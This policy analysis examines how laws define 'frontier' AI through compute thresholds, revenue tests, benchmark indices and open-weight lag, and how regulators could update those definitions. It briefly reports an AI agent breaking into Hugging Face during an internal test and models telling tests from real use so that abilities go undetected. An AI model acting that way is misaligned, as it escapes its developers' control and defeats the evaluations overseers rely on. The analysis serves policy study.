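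The spending condition is new. The June draft used only a revenue threshold of $500 million a year, which Hendrix expected to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A laboratory with billions from investors but few customers would have fallen below it. The July bill only partly closes this gap, because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending conditions, and one with nothing to sell stays in the lowest tier however much it spends.

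Representative Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, published a summary of a revised version on November 19, 2026. The reported change is that more protective state laws would stay in place. The revised bill's text was still unpublished a week later, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), so the July definitions remain the only ones in legislative language.

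The AI Kill Switch Act, the subject of the same article, uses dollar thresholds instead of a count of operations. It would cover a system if training it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. As cloud prices fall, the training-cost threshold corresponds to more compute. If prices fell by a factor of 1.65 a year, one estimate of the yearly gain in chip efficiency, $100 million would buy about 4.5 times as much compute after three years.

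The earnings condition is a greater weakness, because a new system has no earnings from the previous year. Unless officials treat it as a continuation of its predecessor, it could be on the market for months before the law applied to it. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, but the bill covers only systems that operators offer to third parties.

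The public announcements of the remaining federal proposals are less specific. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, the November announcement of the SAFE AI Act from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), gives no threshold, although Jacobs promises a law "built to adapt as the technology changes". Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service on December 3, refers to "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development".

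| Text | Compute line | Money condition | Who may change the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Commerce Department |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Over 10^26, or enough to match a 2024 model of that size | None | Performance clause adjusts it automatically |
| SB 1047, final (vetoed) | Over 10^26, or at least 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model | Over $100 million to train, or $10 million to fine-tune | State agency, from 2027 |
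| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue for heavier duties | Legislature |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25, as a presumption | None | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Over 10^26 | Revenue and spending tiers | Commerce Department, upward only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Over $100 million to train and $500 million earned | Not applicable |

### More models cross a fixed line

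When the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer exceptional. If the largest run used 10^26 FLOP and growth continued at that rate, a run of the same size three years later would use less than 1% as much compute as the largest.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models the existing training-compute thresholds would capture. They first projected the world's total computing for AI. Past data suggested that it would grow 6.3 times a year, and a more detailed forecast suggested 3.4 times. They averaged the two, giving the forecast three times as much weight, and got about 4.1. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of this computing on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

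Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, drawn from Epoch AI's list of notable models, roughly 90% of each year's training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, about 9% to models in the next factor of ten, and so on down. The size of the largest run itself was uncertain, so they let it take anywhere from 5% to 50% of a year's total. They then ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The medians were:

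| Number of models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, running total | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, running total | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, running total | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are wide, at 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold and 45 to 148 above the US threshold. Each year adds more models than the year before.

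The bottom row shows the effect of a relative threshold. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that would cover any new model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, with the threshold updated every three months. The number of new models covered stays at about 15 a year because the threshold rises with the largest run. The other rows give running totals, which exaggerate the contrast because they include old models. Counting only new models, the medians still imply 48 above 10^25 in 2028 and 34 above 10^26, two to three times as many as under the relative threshold.

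An agency planning its staff should not count on a steady 15 a year. The interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35, and the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. Kumar and Manning tested their method on those four years, and every count fell within their 90% intervals. However, they had fitted the model to data that included those years, so the test shows that the method can reproduce past counts but is weaker evidence of how well it predicts future ones.

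In April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Forecasts based on its list are probably too low, because the list omits models that attract little attention, although it misses few near the top of the compute range. The number of models a law covers may also differ from these forecasts. Some of the models are available only in China, and the EU Act may not apply to image and video generators, but companies that modify a model may acquire duties of their own.

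Revenue conditions limit the number of companies under supervision but not the number of models. If five large firms trained most of the 81 models expected above 10^26 by 2028, a regulator would still have to understand many models, including some years behind the best.

### Capable models fall below it

Algorithmic efficiency works in the opposite direction. If it improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take only about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. Every American law would cover a model with that capability today, but an equally capable model trained in three years would fall below even the European threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, which delays this loss of coverage by about two years.

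The pace of improvement in training efficiency is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues cite a range from a factor of two to a factor of six a year. After three years, a capability that initially took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 1.25 × 10^25 at the low end of that range and less than 5 × 10^23 at the high end.

A fixed compute threshold can therefore be too low for some models and too high for others. By 2028, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could cover a large, unremarkable model trained with old methods and miss a smaller, more capable one. Raising the threshold would exclude the first model but miss more models like the second, while lowering it would cover more models of both kinds.

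Reasoning models further weaken the link between compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can match a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total, 8 × 10^25, is under the American line even if SB 53's method counts both stages, but by those estimates the model could perform like one with 3 × 10^26 FLOP or more of ordinary pre-training. It may do better still when users pay for longer answers, but none of the compute lines in the table counts operations a model performs after release.

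Distillation is harder to fit into a compute test, because most of the computing went into training someone else's model and the developer reports only the computing it did itself. The EU recital would add the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but that is a small fraction of what it took to train the model that generated the data. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, though a copy as cheap as Alpaca would still have fallen below that threshold.

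### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede most of these points. They argue that compute is the best tool for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but advise against using it alone to decide what a developer must do about a model's risks. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results would determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator could require some precautions from the start, provided it could lift them if they proved unnecessary.

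Existing rules mostly work this way. The executive order required developers of models above the compute threshold to report their plans, security measures and test results. The EU Act requires developers to notify regulators, evaluate their models, report incidents and take measures to reduce serious risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether each frontier model could pose a catastrophic risk.

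The filter argument is a good answer to complaints that a threshold covers harmless models. If the first step is only a notice and some tests, a mistake burdens the developer relatively little. The argument is a weaker answer to concerns about capable models below the threshold, because nobody tests them. Heim and Koessler leave some of these models to other regulation and expect the relationship between compute and risk to shift gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust, though not much at a rate of threefold a year.

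Heim and Koessler suggest adding other measures as compute becomes less reliable. Capability tests would help identify the most capable models, and user numbers would help identify the most widely used. They also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts raw compute for better algorithms and so would directly address the efficiency problem. All of these are harder to measure early. Before training, a developer does not know how its model will score or how many people will use it, so regulators would still need compute for the initial sorting. The EU's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP is the closest current law comes to a way of catching models that a compute threshold misses.

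Heim and Koessler do not think the compute threshold should always fall as training becomes more efficient. A regulator should raise it if experience shows that models just above it pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brings in many small developers who can hardly afford to comply. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks. Someone has to reassess all this every year or two, and American law makes that difficult.

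### Changing the number in US law

The United States has tried to regulate computing power by a fixed number before. In the 1990s and early 2000s, export controls defined a "supercomputer" by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. The measure itself eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", in the words of *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

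The comparison with AI is imperfect because the limit on supercomputers became outdated mainly by covering too much, whereas a training compute threshold can also cover too little. But the last stage of the supercomputer story is a fair warning that the power to revise a threshold helps only as long as the threshold measures the right thing. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute figures but not replace compute with another test, and the FRONTIER Act has the same limitation.

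Even a simple revision takes time. Congress can amend a statute whenever it has the votes, but gathering them is rarely quick. A federal agency can usually amend its own regulations more easily, but it must normally publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them, and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) collects estimates from several agencies that range from six months to more than four years. The average is about 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. A small change to a definition might go faster, but White House review typically adds several months for economically significant rules.

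At the rates given above, the largest training run would grow about elevenfold in 1.5 years, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall to about a fifth. In 3.5 years, the largest run would grow about 280-fold, and the compute needed would fall to about one-fiftieth. A threshold that was sensible when an agency proposed it could easily be outdated by the time the agency adopted it.

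The courts are another obstacle. Until 2024, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one with up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Without that deference, the department would be more likely to lose today.

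If Congress passed a law like the May 2024 version of SB 1047, someone would have to work out each year how much compute was needed to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Unless the law explicitly gave an agency that task, a developer could challenge the agency's answer in court. An agency that expected lawsuits might also set its figures more cautiously. This performance comparison would keep the definition current, but it would also be the part of the definition most exposed to litigation, since a fixed compute threshold leaves a court little to interpret.

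Congress can avoid much of this by clearly authorising an agency to define the term and update it. Two constitutional doctrines limit how much Congress can delegate. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance, which could well include the scope of AI regulation. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give the agency some guiding principle. Courts have applied that requirement leniently since the 1930s, but the Supreme Court may tighten it. If Congress simply left an agency to decide what counts as frontier AI, the law might be struck down.

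Congress can speed up the process by setting deadlines, shortening the comment period or letting a rule take effect before comments arrive. An agency can also skip some steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on chip exports to China. In a more unusual case, an agency used the exception for decades to set weekly limits on farm product sales, because it could not predict markets and weather a month ahead.

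The definition could also be tied to a standard that someone else keeps up to date. Federal regulations must name a particular version of a standard, but Congress can write a law that covers future versions. The federal definition of a "drug" refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, including future editions, and toy safety law requires regulators to adopt revisions of an industry standard. A frontier AI law could refer in the same way to a regularly updated measure of capability or effective compute, but this would first require a standards body that both Congress and the companies trusted.

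The FRONTIER Act avoids some of these obstacles but adds a waiting period. It explicitly authorises a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to change the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, so *Loper Bright* should pose little difficulty. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, follow the ordinary notice-and-comment process and wait at least 180 days before a change takes effect. If the rulemaking takes six months, Van Arsdale and Frazier's shortest estimate, a revision would take about a year.

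The Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds, which creates a new obstacle. This limit may be meant to assure small developers that no official can bring them under the law without a vote in Congress. Yet the bill also requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best captures models posing catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. If they let developers use 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that could help make a biological weapon, the Under Secretary could report the problem but could not bring the model under the law.

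## Why the frontier is hard to locate

A law can follow the relative definitions and refer to "the most capable models" instead of counting operations. An official then has to find out which models those are. This is difficult even with a clear definition, because the best models may not be public and the answer changes with the choice of tests and the money an evaluator spends on running them.

### Results, internal models and products

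On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The same week, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms, and both companies are withholding their methods.

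Outsiders can learn little about a model from results like these. Anyone can check the theorem, but the proof does not show how many attempts the model needed, how much computing power it used or how often it would succeed on a similar problem. The public cannot yet judge the cryptography results.

It is even harder to tell how far internal models are ahead of released ones in general. In November OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict unseen text after pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points to a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. But the same record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training. The gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal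 model is evidence of progress, but nobody can tell from it how much more the internal model can do.

A released product also differs from the model behind it. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains. Paying subscribers get Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Government evaluators sometimes test a version that ordinary customers cannot use. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports scores for American models tested with their safeguards switched off.

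A law about "the most capable models" should specify whether unreleased models count. An internal model that outperforms every model on the market would qualify, but officials would not know it existed unless its developer had to report it. If unreleased models also set the standard, rival developers cannot tell whether their own models qualify. The EU AI Act compares models with the capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced ones, which could arguably exclude results that a company keeps to itself. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use, since a model can cause harm without reaching customers. Requiring developers to report internal models confidentially would make such audits possible, and the law could still use released models as the public standard of comparison.

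### Uneven capability

Bengio and colleagues call AI capability "jagged" because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at some simpler ones. The leader in one field may also trail in another. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index with 166 points, it set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Fable 5.2 later beat both GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a coding test, but Gemini stayed ahead on a test of business workflows.

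Differences in ability between fields matter most when one of the fields is dangerous. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, close behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The same month, UK AISI and CAISI tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The most cyber-capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. An official who relied on the general index would have thought Kimi K3 almost as dangerous in this field as the leading models.

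The weight given to each field can decide which model ranks higher. In April CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro against several American ones, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Where CAISI used more than one test in a field, the table shows the average.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | 70% | 59% |
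| Natural sciences | 82% | 82% |
| Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | 94% | 96% |

Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by about 71% to 63% when all five fields have equal weight, but DeepSeek V4 Pro leads by about 89% to 88% when only mathematics and the natural sciences count. CAISI weights the fields equally, which is reasonable but not the only option.

Comparisons with people are even harder to reduce to one number. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on PhD-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that a single scale cannot reproduce both patterns. A legislator worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons would do better to require a test in each of those fields than to rely on a model's overall rank.

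### How the indices rank models

Epoch AI's index combines 41 benchmarks. Since not every model has taken every test, Epoch AI uses a method from education that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced this approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should score about 72% on it. WeirdML has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score about 59%.

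Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the benchmark scores. It then adjusts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its level. The choice of benchmarks affects how much each field counts, although nobody sets those weights by hand.

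Artificial Analysis used nine evaluations of economically useful tasks for its main index in July. It also publishes indices for fields such as law and finance, with weights that depend on how often each skill appears in real work, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*.

A law should not define the frontier by a fixed score on Artificial Analysis's main index, because the index's tests change. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in July. After Artificial Analysis changed the tests, the newer Fable 5.1 scored 53, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports. Yet Fable 5.1 is ahead of Fable 5 on the separate Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis has for comparisons over time. A legal threshold of 55 on the main index would have covered Fable 5 but not its stronger successor.

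The two main indices largely agree on the current leaders. Epoch AI's index places Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level at the top (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first at maximum effort, but the leading models tie at 62 points if Fable runs at a lower setting (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

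A third benchmark, GDPx, puts GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its weak results in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they chose fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and excluded government and real estate. A different model might well come first on a benchmark with more ordinary office work.

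An official can therefore identify the leading group with some confidence, but not always the single best model. This favours rules that cover all models close to the best over rules that depend on which model ranks first. The group also changes quickly, so a law that uses a ranking needs to state the date of the comparison. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

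### Effort, tools and spending

Most leading models let the user choose how much computing power to use on an answer, so the same model can have several scores on one test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Fable ran at its maximum setting and Astra at one called "xhigh". It adds that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model.

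Astra scored higher and cost less in that comparison. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, an official would rank Fable first if spending were unlimited but might rank Astra first under a set budget.

A model's score also depends on the software, often called scaffolding, that gives the model tools and manages its work over many steps. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. CAISI thinks this is likely due to differences in instructions, scaffolding and the amount of text each model may process.

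How close a model appears to the frontier also depends on how many attempts it gets. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). One success is weak evidence for that rate, but an attacker could afford more attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run of the same maximum length costs $46 with GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

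A statute should leave these test conditions to a regulator, who can update them as prices fall. For a rule about misuse, the regulator should allow as many attempts and as much computing power in testing as a determined attacker could afford. Tests run on an ordinary customer's budget would miss abilities that appear only with more attempts or computing power.

### Tests and real work

A model that scores highly may still be unable to do a job. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its staff's work, and Hong reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted.

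According to Naam, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's benchmark trend would predict. Naam attributes the gap partly to researchers' reliance on benchmark tasks that a machine can grade. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so the gap may be different there.

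Tests can also understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. The cyberattack simulation probably overstates the model's ability, because the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Benchmarks may still rank models correctly despite these errors. If all models do somewhat worse in real use, their order may stay the same. The order becomes unreliable when one developer has tuned its model to the tests more than others have. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, suspected that Kimi K3's benchmark results were better than its practical performance. An official deciding a close case should therefore want some tests that developers have not seen and evidence from real use.

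### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it privately, and its developer cannot take it back. The lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough estimate of how long defenders have before a new capability becomes widely available without effective safeguards.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

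*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index instead. It measures each open model's lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the open model's weights becoming public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the leading open model, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind on December 1.

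CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is higher, at about eight months. Other evaluators, including AISI and yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, have assessed the same model, which makes it easier to see why the estimates differ.

| Source of the estimate | Tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro performs like | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as CAISI reads its data | Benchmarks DeepSeek selected | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
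| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI | 70 short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and some of them are not public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and the answers may leak into training data. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's data show a widening gap between American and Chinese models while the Artificial Analysis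 index shows a fairly steady one. But CAISI's use of private tests could plausibly explain its high figure without a political motive.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. A yearly average does not show such changes.

A lag in months also doesn't directly measure the difference in ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points on the Progress Index when Fable 5.2 led with 368. When models improve faster, each month of lag represents a larger difference. Percentages can also mislead, because a small difference in score can take a long time to close. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a gap of only 81.1 to 83.4 on the LiveBench test.

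Not everyone who downloads the best open models can run them. Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.5 terabytes. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put their general lag behind the frontier at 4.4 months, but Tom's Hardware points out that the best open model that fits on one server is about 10 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. The best one that fits on a single chip is 23 points below. A state or a large criminal group could rent enough hardware to run the biggest models, so a regulator concerned about such attackers should use the 4.4-month lag.

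These figures exclude models that developers have kept private. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with internal models, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

The disagreement makes no difference for some rules. Every estimate of the lag is less than a year, so the best open models count as frontier models under a definition that allows a one-year lag, at least if the comparison uses released models. A six-month limit would be much harder to apply, because DeepSeek V4 Pro would be inside it by some methods and outside it by others.

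The size of the lead also affects whether American companies would agree to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Even if they settled on six months, they would still have to agree on how to measure the lead.

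## What makes a future system foreseeable or speculative

Evaluators who disagree about a model can run more tests on it. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a drafter who wants a law to cover one has to rely on arguments. Opponents often call these arguments speculative. Supporters often reply that the system is only a few years away, which does not answer the objection, because a claim about 2060 can be better supported than a claim about next year.

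### Possible, plausible and probable

In the weakest sense, a system is possible if no law of nature forbids it. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, a critique of nanotechnology ethics, calls this physical possibility and distinguishes it from technical possibility, which covers only what people can build. Human brains show that matter can think, and there is no obvious reason they should be the upper limit, so a machine that outperforms people at every mental task is probably physically possible. This does not show that engineers can build one with the chips, money and methods they will have.

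A claim is plausible if someone can describe a route from today's systems to the future one without relying on an unknown discovery. It is probable if the evidence makes it more likely than not, usually by a stated date. It is speculative if the person making it offers no demonstration, trend or mechanism. "Speculative" describes the support for a claim, not how likely it is, so a speculative claim can turn out to be true. It can also stop being speculative as soon as someone finds a good argument for it.

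A foreseeable extension is a future system that people can describe from techniques and trends they have already observed. Such systems usually arrive soon, but none of the terms in this section is defined by date. Nordmann's example of a reasonable long-range claim is global warming, where projections run decades ahead but start from an observed trend and need no scientific breakthrough. By contrast, the claim that some laboratory will cut the cost of training a thousandfold next month is only a guess if it comes without a mechanism.

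People also disagree about what counts as support. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) suggests that this is one reason researchers split into "near-term" and "long-term" camps. In the paper's example, one researcher may see the failures of present AI systems as small-scale proof that advanced systems will be hard to align with human values, while another sees the same failures as quirks of today's designs that are weak evidence about later ones. A law that covers "plausible" risks without specifying what kinds of evidence can establish plausibility leaves that dispute to whoever enforces it.

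### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers on AI use these two labels for a mixture of different things. They separate four dimensions:

- Capabilities: whether a concern is about current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future.
- Certainty: whether people understand the issue fairly well or it remains uncertain.
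- Extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or mainly very large ones.

Each dimension is a spectrum, and a concern can be at the near end of one and the far end of another. For example, today's algorithms perpetuate injustices that could affect inequality for a very long time, so the system is current but the impact is distant. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected such cases because the usual labels don't cover them. Conversely, the unreleased models that recently found weaknesses in cryptography were ahead of anything on the market, but the weaknesses are in systems people use today.

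Some definitions classify near-term issues by when they occur but long-term issues by how advanced AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a 2017 guide that defines near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise, or become much greater, when AI is far more advanced. A problem that exists today and will get much worse as AI improves, such as automated fraud, fits both definitions.

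This confusion can obscure what people disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume superhuman AI was imminent. Etzioni had used evidence about when a capability would arrive to answer a claim about how severe its harm could be. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two sides actually disagreed more about whether working on the problem now was important and likely to achieve anything.

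People who focus on the most extreme possible harms usually have to accept weaker evidence. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was questioning how certain the harms are, and whether anyone can do useful work on a problem they know so little about.

A drafter can address the four dimensions in separate clauses. The definition of covered systems covers capabilities, and the list of harms covers impacts and extremity. Addressing certainty requires a standard of evidence, which bills often lack.

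### Nordmann's "if and then" and Roache's reply

Nordmann's article is a leading attack on speculation about technology. Ethicists at the time were debating implants that read thoughts and treatments that end ageing, but the argument applies to any technology that does not exist yet:

1. Debate about a future technology usually starts from a conditional statement: if people could build it, a certain problem would arise. Such a statement can be true and harmless.
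2. As the debate goes on, the "if" disappears. Speakers treat the technology as being on its way and the problem as one that needs an answer now.
3. They thereby skip the question of whether present knowledge gives any reason to expect the technology.
4. Ethical attention is scarce, so time spent on an improbable technology is time taken from developments already under way.
5. People should therefore not mistake such debates for foresight. They should ask how credible the promises are and what those promises demand of society today.

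The debate about ageing shows the shift most clearly. If people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann accepts this conditional but objects to the shortened version, in which anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is complicit in murder, however remote success may be. Nordmann also gives an example about AI, in which some futurists had argued that if machines gained more agency, criminal law would have to hold them responsible, so legislators should start adjusting the law.

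Extrapolation is a common way to lose the "if" in a claim about the future. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, a similar rate of progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. But two measurements are too few to show what a similar rate would be. If patients had gained the same number of bits each year, they would have reached about 170 bits a minute by 2020, a little over 20 letters. If their speed had kept growing twentyfold every four years, they would have reached about 1.4 million bits a minute.

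A critic who demands evidence for a trend can also underestimate it. Nordmann doubted that any existing trend led to speech-like communication, which now looks too pessimistic. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported an implant that turned a patient's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, a bit under half the pace of conversation. Part of the objection still holds, because the implant decodes attempts to speak, not thoughts.

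The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. In *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, de Jong (2025) counts her among the scholars who think ethical debate should not be limited to current technology. Roache argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, scientists would have no ethical guidance as they made new discoveries, and some of the most important ethical projects would become impossible. She considered speculation a "red herring" and thought people should put their effort where it would achieve the most value. On this view, preparing for an unlikely but sufficiently bad outcome can take priority over preparing for a likely but trivial one.

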